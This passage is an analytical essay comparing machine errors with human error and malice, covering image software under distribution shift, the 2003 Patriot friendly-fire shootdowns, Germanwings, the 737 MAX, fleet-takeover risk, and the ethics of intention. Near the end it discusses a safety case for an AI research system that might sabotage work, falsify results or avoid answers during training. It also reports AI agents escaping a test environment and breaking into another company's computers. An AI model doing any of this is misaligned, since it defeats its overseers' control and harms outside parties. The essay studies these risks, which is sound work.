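Nothing broke between steps 3 and 4. Anyone who saw only the clear-weather results would have greatly overestimated the software's performance in bad weather.

Software trained in one kind of bad weather did better on the mixtures, but it still found only about a quarter of the objects in the worst set. The researchers also had the software learn simple rules for rejecting its own mistakes, such as that a pedestrian and a vehicle should not overlap. On the worst set, these rules raised the share of its reports that were correct from 16 to 54 percent. They could not recover objects the software had missed. In a weapon, such rules might prevent an attack on something wrongly reported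 as a tank, but they would not reveal a child the software had failed to detect.

This experiment used a 2020 design and very few training pictures, and the researchers did not test people on the same pictures. Newer systems learn from far larger collections. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them with about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that were either marginal to the scene or unusual in form. The systems did notably worse on these than on ordinary examples. The researchers chose objects that other image software had handled badly, so some drop was to be expected, and the result does not show how often such failures would happen on a real street. It does suggest that different systems have trouble with the same pictures, so an army that bought its drones from two suppliers might get less protection against shared faults than it hoped.

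A good test score can hide this weakness. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most tests of such systems use the same sort of everyday photographs they were trained on, and a system that scores well may do much worse with unusual lighting or viewpoints.

Bad weather changes how things look, but other changes can be just as harmful. If *x* is a picture and *y* is its correct label, the definitions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) come to this:

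| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p*(*x*), how the pictures look | *p*(*y* given *x*), the right label for each picture | Fog settles on a road |
| Label shift | *p*(*y*), how common each type of object is | *p*(*x* given *y*), how each type looks | Most trucks on the road used to be military and are now civilian |
| Concept shift | *p*(*y* given *x*), the right label for a picture | *p*(*x*), how the pictures look | An army starts moving troops in ordinary buses |

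Training image software on more pictures of fog would not help it with the buses, because they look the same as before. A soldier who hears about the buses on the radio can allow for them at once, but someone has to retrain the software or change its rules.

The Pentagon's Maven software, which picks out objects in drone and satellite images, had this kind of problem in Ukraine. According to ARI, an American advocacy group that wants tighter rules on military AI, Maven had been trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. ARI says it was of little use for tracking refugees after Russia invaded, until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI argues that software used in a new place will give confident wrong answers that its operators cannot reliably catch in real time. People did notice the problem in this case, but they were tracking refugees and had weeks to compare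 the results with other information, while someone choosing targets might have only minutes.

### When the person becomes safer

Suppose a machine errs in 1 percent of cases like those in its tests and 20 percent of unfamiliar cases, while a person errs in 3 percent of the first kind and 5 percent of the second. In testing, the machine makes a third as many errors as the person. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases in real use, the machine's error rate is 0.01(1 − *u*) + 0.20*u*, or 0.01 + 0.19*u*, and the person's is 0.03(1 − *u*) + 0.05*u*, or 0.03 + 0.02*u*. The two rates are equal when *u* is 2/17, or about 12 percent, and the person is safer when the share is higher than that.

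| Share of unfamiliar cases | Machine's error rate | Person's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 12% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.0% |

A buyer who knows only the test results cannot tell which row applies. The share may also change after the purchase, and in a war the enemy has a reason to raise it.

The best arrangement would give the familiar cases to the machine and the rest to the person. With 20 percent of cases unfamiliar, this would bring the error rate down to 1.8 percent (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05), better than either could do alone. But it requires a way to recognise the unfamiliar cases. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods of detecting them, including how quickly they work, for the kind of software a search-and-rescue drone might carry. If the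 detector catches only half of the unfamiliar cases, the error rate is 3.3 percent, barely better than the person's 3.4 percent. It would be higher still if someone who takes over only occasionally does worse than someone who does the job all day.

### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot air defence battery has a radar, launchers and a computer that classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode the battery needs an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

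On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria had to cover many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its airfield met them. The crew's screen showed a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

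The Tornado had not answered because its identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider pattern of air traffic. The British inquiry also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

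The American inquiry was less critical of the Patriot. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the rules. Both inquiries found that the Tornado's equipment had failed, but the British one also explained why that failure was enough to kill two people.

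After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed. In his account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the computer fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own sensor, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

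Other accounts differ, even on whether a person decided to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the official investigation concluded that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, as the team's observations had in Kabul, and the command centre ordered the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 study in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". The F-18 case suggests that engineers cannot always explain the failures of older weapons like the Patriot, although ARI contrasts these weapons with modern AI because they follow fixed rules and their failures could be explained afterwards.

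The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. Over the same 30 days, American and allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but 2 of the 11 targets the Patriots engaged.

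Crews had learned to trust the computer because the Army expected heavy missile attacks. Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly sorties, it would give 900 true alarms and probably no false ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would almost always be right. In Iraq the same computer would give nine true alarms and about two false ones. This label shift makes false alarms a larger share of the total, as the small number of fighters did in the village example.

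### Why a supervisor is a weak safeguard

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as other evidence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe it as people surrendering their judgement to the system. Hawley thinks it contributed to both shootdowns. An operator who watches a screen for days while the computer makes no mistakes may lose both the habit of checking and the skill to take over. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

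Even an alert and sceptical supervisor may be of little use if he cannot recognise the failure. He helps only if he is more likely to block a wrong attack than a right one. If a false alarm and a real one produce the same symbol, and he has no other information, he can only guess. A crew that blocked half of all launches at random would have saved one of the two aircraft on average, but would also have let through four or five of the nine missiles. To do better, the crew needed evidence that the computer had not already used, such as a controller's report that a Tornado was due to land.

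More time doesn't always help either. ARI proposes that the law require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, and it estimates that less than ten seconds were available in the Tornado case. The British inquiry, which had the witness statements, estimated about a minute. A five-second minimum would not have helped a crew that failed to discover the mistake in a minute.

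Supervision works better when the mistake is visible. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) cites a trial in which South Wales police used face recognition at 15 public events. The software correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding warrants and wrongly flagged 2,451 others, so 91 percent of its alarms were false. An officer with a few minutes can compare the face with the photograph, so most of those false alarms need not harm anyone. Dietterich doubts that the same software would be safe in a body camera, because an officer facing someone who might be armed has no time to compare them.

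Hawley reports that Army crews now learn to question the computer's classifications, but similar incidents still happen in tests, especially when events depart from the script. According to Brookings, operators must now use manual mode to engage aircraft, though they usually leave missiles to automatic mode. This rule alone would not have protected either aircraft in 2003, because the computer had reported missiles both times.

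### Whether strange failures are worse at the same rate

Some people think that such failures are worse than human errors even when they are no more common. The argument goes:

1. People protect themselves largely by planning around dangers that they can anticipate.
2. Nobody can anticipate some of the ways in which machines fail.
3. So people cannot plan around those failures.
4. At the same rate, a danger that people cannot plan around is worse than one that they can.
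5. So those failures are worse than human errors at the same rate.

The argument draws on ordinary experience. A pedestrian who sees a car weaving at closing time steps back from the kerb because she knows what drunk drivers do. But a robotaxi that is about to misread a closed lane may drive in a way that gives the people working there no warning.

However, individual human lapses are also hard to predict. Nobody knows which driver will fall asleep tonight, but people know that drivers fall asleep more often at night and on long trips, and engineers can learn similar things about machines. The army could have foreseen the Patriot's failure in this sense, although the crew could not. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said exercises had shown the system identifying too few aircraft, and the Defense Science Board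 called the poor performance of the identification signals "not exactly a surprise". Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

Relying on the fourth premise also risks counting the same advantage twice. If pedestrians avoid drunk drivers, some who would otherwise have died survive, so the human death rate is already lower. A machine that matches that rate has matched what drivers and wary pedestrians achieve together. Wariness also has drawbacks, such as staying at home on a Saturday night, that are not included in the death rate. Familiar dangers can also go on killing people at a high rate. Most people cross the road even though everyone knows that drivers look at their phones.

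The third premise is too strong, because people can prepare for failures they cannot describe. Dietterich summarises research on "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of aircraft carriers, which assume their equipment can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. They study near misses, practise improvising and let anyone halt an operation. An army can also give a drone fewer missiles, which limits the damage from any fault, foreseen or not. These measures take effort, and Hawley thinks Patriot units still fall short of the standard of high-reliability organisations.

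People also learn to expect unfamiliar failures as they use a system. Waymo's engineers now know that its cars can misread closed freeway lanes, and Patriot crews know that what their screen shows as a missile may be a friendly jet. But people may die before anyone learns the lesson, and a software update can make it obsolete. Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that the problem is worse for weapons that keep learning in the field, because they change after testers certify them. In war, the enemy can also learn how a system fails and cause the failure deliberately. ARI mentions an experiment in which pieces of tape made image software read a stop sign as a speed limit.

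These replies weaken the argument, but it keeps some force. If two dangers occur at the same rate, the strangeness of one adds little harm beyond the fear it causes. But strange failures are a reason to doubt that the rates are the same, because a machine that errs where nobody expected may err more often in conditions nobody tested.

### When the machine changes who dies

Suppose that human drivers kill ten pedestrians a year in a city. Self-driving cars would save all ten but kill one person whom human drivers would not have hit. Would that person's family have a legitimate complaint, even though nine fewer people would die?

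They can truthfully say that he would be alive if the city had kept its drivers. If nobody could have known who would die, the city can answer, as it can for the ten-times-safer machines, that the change cut everyone's yearly risk, including his, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

That answer fails if the machines are more dangerous to some people than to others. If 1,000 of the residents use wheelchairs, and the machines kill only by failing to recognise a wheelchair, the risk to each wheelchair user rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the risk to everyone else falls to zero. Waymo's breakdown by type of crash would not show such a pattern, because it groups all pedestrians together.

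Careful people may also be worse off. A woman who never walks near traffic after dark might have cut her risk from human drivers to 1 in 200,000. If the machines fail at random, her caution does not protect her, and her risk doubles to 1 in 100,000. This is the most convincing form of the worry about failures nobody can plan around. The average death rate already reflects the benefit of caution, but it does not show who gets that benefit.

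The wheelchair users and the careful woman therefore have a complaint about who bears the risk, and a lower death toll does not resolve it. This does not mean that the city should keep its human drivers. The ten people whom those drivers would kill have a complaint too, and each of them would lose as much as the machine's one victim. Their complaint is easier to overlook because nobody can ever name them, whereas the machine's victim is known.

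Any moral difference between the city killing one person and letting other people kill ten seems too small to outweigh nine lives. The city decides who may drive on its streets in either case, and the machine does not aim at anyone.

The complaint does give wheelchair users a strong claim to compensation, to have the fault corrected first, and to have the machines kept off the streets where wheelchair users are most at risk until then. If the city could correct the fault cheaply and does not, it cannot defend itself by citing the ten people it saved, because it could have saved both them and the wheelchair user.

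## Deliberate harm as a danger

The city's driverless cars would kill people by accident. Even leaving morality aside, a person who wants to kill is a different hazard, because he can choose where, when and how to do the most damage.

Suppose a chemical plant has 100 valves, and only one of them releases poison gas. On average, 50 people are close enough for the gas to kill them, but at shift change there are 200. A tired technician who opens a wrong valve at a random time has a 1 in 100 chance of opening the gas valve, so his mistake kills 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 people on average. A saboteur opens the gas valve at shift change and kills 200, so one act of sabotage is as dangerous as 400 such mistakes.

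A technician who opens a gas valve by mistake will probably raise the alarm when he sees what he has done, while a saboteur may have cut the alarm's wires the night before. If the plant's owner locks the valve, the technician can no longer make that mistake, but the saboteur can steal the key or drill through the pipe.

Many attackers are less competent than this, because they act on impulse, choose badly or lose their nerve. Deliberate harm may also be so rare that error is still the greater danger, as it would be at a plant where technicians made more than 400 mistakes for each act of sabotage. To compare the two, a manager needs to know how likely sabotage is, and past attacks are a poor guide.

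### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Engineers who assess a nuclear plant estimate the probability of each failure, partly from past failures, and multiply it by the harm that would follow. Some analysts have assessed terrorism similarly, multiplying the probability of an attack by its probability of success and by the harm a successful attack would do. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this is a mistake, because an attacker can respond to what the defender believes and can learn things the defender does not know.

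They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. He carries out the third, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. A different attacker might carry out the attack that the experts ranked as most likely to succeed. Even a random ranking would then come true. Forecasts do not affect whether an earthquake happens.

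Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker who wants only to succeed can strike port A, where an attack has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, or port B, where the chance is 60 percent. A successful attack on an unprotected port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000.

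If the attacker knows no more than the defender, he attacks port B, and the defender should protect B heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case he attacks B. Otherwise he tries port A, where an attack works 30 percent of the time. If the defender has protected only B, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000. If the defender has protected both ports, it is (0.6 + 0.12) × 200,000 = 144,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out.

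The last row of the table adds an attacker who is not in their example. He does not research whether an attack would work, but he can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible.

| Attacker | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender protects both |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what the defender knows | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Learns whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
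| Sees the defences and wants the most deaths | 300,000 | 120,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who cannot tell which attacker he faces should choose the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that is protecting both ports, which lowers the worst figure from 300,000 to 144,000. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar difference in a mathematical model. The best policy against chance was to spend the money on the sites where it reduced harm most, while the best policy against an adversary was to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

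Brown and Cox also conclude, less convincingly, that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both ports, because he then doesn't attack if neither attack would work. That happens 28 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.4), but the attacks he forgoes would have failed and done no harm. He still succeeds the other 72 percent of the time, as often as an attacker who can research only B and more often than one who can research neither.

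Records of past malice are still useful. The number of murders in a large country usually changes slowly from year to year, because it is the sum of many people's separate decisions and few murderers take the total into account. Records are much less useful for predicting a rare attacker who studies a particular defence. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* quotes the risk analyst Gregory Parnell, who warns that treating such people as chance hazards may underestimate the risk. Old records also become less useful when a new machine changes what an attack could achieve.

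### Germanwings and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2016) describes how he waited until he was alone. Twenty-nine seconds after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The descent took just over ten minutes. He did not answer air traffic controllers, and he kept the door locked while someone outside asked him to open it and then struck it violently.

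He had made similar altitude selections on the previous flight, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016). The selections had no effect because the autopilot was already taking the aircraft down to land. This may have been a rehearsal, but the flight would have counted as safe in a record of accidents.

Several doctors knew he was ill. One diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended hospital treatment, but neither that doctor nor his psychiatrist told any authority. BEA concluded that the airline and regulators could not have stopped him from flying that day, because nobody had informed them. It suggested that he probably feared losing his licence, that he might have lost income without the right insurance, and that German rules did not make clear when a doctor should break confidentiality. His illness may affect how much he was to blame, but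 the crash was still deliberate.

The captain could not get in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. The investigators made eleven recommendations on subjects such as medical checks, confidentiality and support for pilots, but none on the design of the door. They considered fingerprint scanners, keys that pilots could carry, and moving the door behind the front lavatory so that pilots would rarely need to leave the secure area. FlightGlobal reports that they rejected these ideas as bad for security, or as too costly for the small benefit, because they thought an attack from the cabin was the greater risk. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," they wrote. European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, which German airlines did until 2017.

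The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX began with false sensor readings. The aircraft's MCAS software lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor caused MCAS to lower the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

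More people had a chance to prevent these deaths. Boeing could have designed MCAS to compare the aircraft's two sensors and described it in the pilots' manual. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface, and landed safely. After the crash, analysts at the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that the uncorrected fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the fleet keep flying, with instructions for pilots. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS acted again.

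Regulators grounded the aircraft for more than a year and a half. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct. Pilots also received new training.

The 737 MAX crashes killed more than twice as many people as the Germanwings crash, but judging whether malfunctions are more dangerous than malice would also require the number of flights exposed to each. The cases do show a difference in how well people can repair the problem. A sensor's behavior does not adapt to get around new software, whereas any change that helps a captain get past a murderous colleague may also help a hijacker get past both of them.

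Official figures on deliberate crashes are sparse and depend heavily on what the analyst counts. FAA researchers attributed 8 of 2,758 fatal American aviation accidents between 2003 and 2012, or about 0.3 percent, to pilots' suicides. None of the eight involved an airliner. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted 136 deaths in airliner accidents worldwide in 2015, but it left out the Germanwings crash and the suspected bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt. Those two killed 374 people, so the accident count omitted most of that year's airliner deaths.

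Removing pilots from aircraft would rule out a suicidal co-pilot, but it would also remove crews like the one that saved the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight.

### Who can still misuse the machine

Replacing a person with a machine removes any harm that person would have done on purpose. For example, it would prevent the crimes that Arkin attributes to soldiers' anger and revenge. But the machine's owner, the person giving it orders, or an intruder who takes control of it could still use it to do deliberate harm.

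Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to find suspected militants in Gaza, shows how much a commander can still decide. In *Automatisierte Todeslisten*, an interview with the German website netzpolitik.org, international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock explains that Lavender gave every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, meant to indicate how likely they were to belong to an armed group or have links to one. The army could set a threshold, and everyone above it became a target. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 would add people to the list without any soldier having to assess them individually. Whether a low threshold is malicious, reckless or mistaken depends on what the commander knows and wants, and a more accurate score would not settle that question.

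Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* presents deliberate use by governments against civilians as the gravest danger of these weapons. In a 2026 article republished by Formosa Deportiva, Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, explains why such a government might prefer machines to soldiers. When crowds in Cairo demanded the resignation of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in 2011, his army made clear that it would not fire on them, and he lost power. Roth thinks Mubarak might have kept power if he had owned autonomous weapons, because they would have fired.

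Tom Malinowski made the same argument earlier in an article for Human Rights Watch (2012). He adds three more cases in which troops would not fire on their own people: the 1991 Soviet coup, Serbia under Slobodan Milosevic and Tunisia under Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali. He concedes that governments can also "program" soldiers to commit terrible crimes. But he thinks most people have limits, set by morality, empathy, loyalty to their community or fear of punishment, so a tyrant can never be certain that an army will obey.

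One objection is that many soldiers have obeyed. Chinese troops fired on crowds in Beijing in 1989. In August 2013, two and a half years after Mubarak fell, Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 people in a day while clearing a protest camp in Cairo. Roth's own article, in Formosa Deportiva's text, cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said that he spent 20 seconds on each target that Lavender produced and was no more than "a stamp of approval". Unlike software, the officers were free to object, but he and others routinely passed the targets on.

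Refusals can save many lives even if they are uncommon. Suppose that a ruler who was sure of obedience would order 20 massacres, each of 500 people. If his soldiers refuse one order in ten, they save 1,000 of the 10,000 victims. But the risk of refusal may also deter him from giving half of the orders, since an army that refuses once may overthrow him. He then gives ten, the soldiers carry out nine, and 4,500 people die instead of 10,000. A historian would find nine massacres and one refusal, but no trace of the ten orders he never gave, and might conclude that soldiers nearly always obey.

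The reply therefore shows that soldiers are an unreliable protection, but a country could still lose a lot by giving them up. Soldiers can also refuse good orders, such as an order to protect a minority they despise, and an obedient machine would be better in that case. Which kind of refusal matters more depends on who gives the orders, and the danger that worries Roth is greatest under the worst rulers.

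A person can also refuse an order that rests on a false alarm. Mark Gubrud writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that the outcome of several Cold War crises depended on one or a few people who would not take the next step. He argues that machines simply execute their programs.

Governments have so far discussed autonomous weapons mainly for use in war. Roth reports that 128 governments met in Geneva in early September 2026 to approve a report that could lead to a treaty, and that American and Russian lawyers made sure it did not cover repression at home. Human Rights Watch expects police forces as well as armies to use these weapons.

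### How likely a takeover would have to be

Whether replacing people with machines reduces harm overall depends on how likely someone is to misuse the whole fleet. Suppose that people doing a dangerous job kill 100 people a year by error and 5 by malice. If machines would kill 20 a year by error and eliminate the deaths from operators' malice, they would save 105 − 20 = 85 lives a year. But an intruder or a corrupt owner who took control of all the machines could kill 8,500 people. If the probability of such a takeover is 1 percent a year, the expected toll is 85 deaths a year, which cancels the lives saved. At any higher probability, the machines kill more people on average than they save.

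The operators' own malice hardly affects this result. If operators never killed anyone on purpose, the machines would save 80 lives a year and the break-even probability would be 0.94 percent. Better machines do not help much either, as the table shows.

| Machines' deaths by error each year | Deaths in a takeover | Break-even probability each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,500 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 8,500 | 1.2% |
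| 20 | 850 | 10% |
| 20 | 85,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose the true probability is 2 percent. The machines would kill an average of 190 people a year, 20 by error and 170 in takeovers, compared with 105 for the people they replaced. Eliminating every error would lower the average only to 170, while limiting what an intruder can do, so that a takeover kills at most 850, would lower it to 37. Engineers could do this by dividing the fleet into separately controlled groups, or by fitting each machine with a physical limit on its speed or force that no software can override.

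Nobody knows *q*. If it were exactly 1 percent, there would be a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a takeover. In that time the machines would have killed about 200 people, compared with 1,050 for human workers, and almost everyone would regard them as a success. If *q* stayed the same, it would take about 300 years without a takeover to be 95 percent confident that it was below 1 percent. But *q* would probably change, because attackers learn and a larger fleet is a more attractive target. If the fleet doubles, both the lives saved and the deaths in a takeover may double, which would leave the break-even probability at 1 percent but give more people a reason to attempt a takeover.

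In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet from miles away, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers were demonstrating the weakness and hurt no one, so the case is evidence that a malicious takeover is possible, but it doesn't indicate how often one would happen.

### Errors that do not fall at random

A low error rate is reassuring only if errors are no more likely where they would do the most harm than elsewhere. Suppose a machine makes a million decisions a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, which is 100 errors. In 100 of the million decisions, an error would kill 1,000 people, and in the others it would do no harm. If errors fall at random, there will be an average of 100 × 100/1,000,000 = 0.01 fatal errors a year, or ten deaths. If all 100 errors fall on the dangerous decisions, 100,000 people will die that year, even though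 the error rate is the same.

A saboteur would concentrate the errors in the dangerous cases. Software errors could also be concentrated there without anyone intending it. Distribution shift may have this effect if the dangerous cases look different from the test cases. A program may also pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, and do harm in the cases where harm serves that goal. Researchers disagree about how likely this is.

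Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might deal with the problem. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the system through debates. One copy of the system breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims, another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a human judgement helps decide the reward. The designers want honest answers to earn the most. The developer then has to defend four claims:

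1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debates.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, *ε*, while the system is in use.
4. With an error rate of *ε*, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument differs from an ordinary reliability test in its fourth claim. The developer cannot support this claim with the average harm of past errors, because the next errors may be the worst possible. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to "low-stakes" settings, in which the most harm any single decision can do (*ρ*), multiplied by the delay before retraining corrects the system (*k*), is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can cost at most $1,000 and the system makes 50 decisions before retraining, the loss is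 at most $50,000, even if all 50 are as bad as possible.

This standard resembles Scharre's damage potential. A single robotaxi is fairly safe by this standard, because one mistake can kill only a few people. A fleet of thousands is safe only if the cars cannot all make their worst mistakes before the company stops them. A missile that can hit a hospital fails the standard however low its error rate, because a single decision can kill many people.

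The safety case is a plan for research, and according to the paper, no one could make a strong case of this kind today. One obstacle is that a system might avoid certain answers during training, so that training never reinforces them even though they would earn a high reward. The developer would then see good results in the debates even though the system had not reached its best play, and the first claim would fail. The paper offers some ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

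In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI caused harm without any part breaking or any person intending it. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI was testing how well these could hack. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) reports that they escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The article says they acted "of their own volition", which suggests that nobody had told them to attack the company.

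If the agents were only pursuing the task the test set them, they did not set out to attack anyone, and they did not pick Hugging Face in order to hurt people. They were still hard to plan for in some of the ways a human attacker is, since they found a way out and did something their developers had not anticipated. A count of earlier escapes would have been a poor guide to the risk, because a more capable agent may find openings that older ones missed.

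Limiting what a system can reach should help against such agents, as it does against a saboteur, but OpenAI's test environment was supposed to impose such limits. Buhl and colleagues would keep their research system in a data centre with no outside connection and reset it after each period of work. That setup should be harder to escape. Their fourth claim depends on this barrier, so a developer would need to test it as thoroughly as the system inside it.

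## Whether intended harm counts for more, and who is to blame for the rest

A plant manager has good reason to fear a saboteur more than a careless technician, because a saboteur looks for ways around the locks. Even if she has allowed for this and correctly estimated how many people each will kill, she still has to decide whether an intended death should count for more than an accidental one.

### Bad outcomes and wrongful acts

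Suppose two roofers fall from the same height and die. One slipped on a tile that a colleague had carelessly left loose, and a colleague pushed the other off. The outcomes seem equally bad, at least if the murderer doesn't kill again. But pushing a man off a roof is a much worse act than leaving a tile loose. Philosophers disagree about what intention adds, mainly about whether it affects what a person is permitted to do.

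Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), proposed that intention include every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable. On his view, nobody can escape responsibility for a death he foresaw by saying he did not want it. Intentions still matter to consequentialists as evidence, since a man who wants to kill is likely to try again. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that Arkin relies on consequentialist reasoning when he argues that robots need only do better than soldiers.

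The doctrine of double effect treats intended harm as harder to justify than foreseen harm, which a person expects but does not aim at. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used a similar idea in the thirteenth century to defend killing in self-defence. In its usual modern form, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect only if:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
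3. The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example involves two pilots in a just war. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill 50 children next door. The other bombs 50 children so that their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Even if both raids shorten the war equally, the doctrine of double effect may permit the first but forbids the second, because the second pilot uses the deaths as a means. Warren Quinn, who defended a version of the doctrine in 1989, explained that the second pilot needs the children to be there, while the first could achieve his aim even if the building next door were empty.

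Many people's reactions only roughly fit the doctrine. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of psychological research, describes experiments in which people found harm least acceptable when it was both intended and involved personal force against the victim. Personal force is not part of the doctrine, so those reactions are not judgements about intention alone.

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the doctrine. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a factory beside a children's hospital. She thought the answer depends on facts about the factory, the hospital and the war, and that it would be absurd to tell him it depends on his intentions. In her view, hoping that the children die would show something terrible about him, but it would not make the raid impermissible if another pilot could rightly carry it out.

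T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons and what they show about the agent's attitude to other people. On his account, the terror bombing is wrong because frightening the enemy is not the kind of military advantage that can justify killing civilians. A pilot can know this without examining his own intentions. Scanlon allows that intention does affect permissibility in some cases, such as when someone deceives another person about what he intends.

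### Two murders or four more accidents

Suppose that machines doing a dangerous job would kill ten people a year, all by accident, while people doing the same job would kill eight, six by accident and two on purpose. If every death counts equally, people are safer. Let *w* be the number of accidental deaths that one deliberate killing counts for. The people's total is then 6 + 2*w*, which equals the machines' 10 when *w* is 2.

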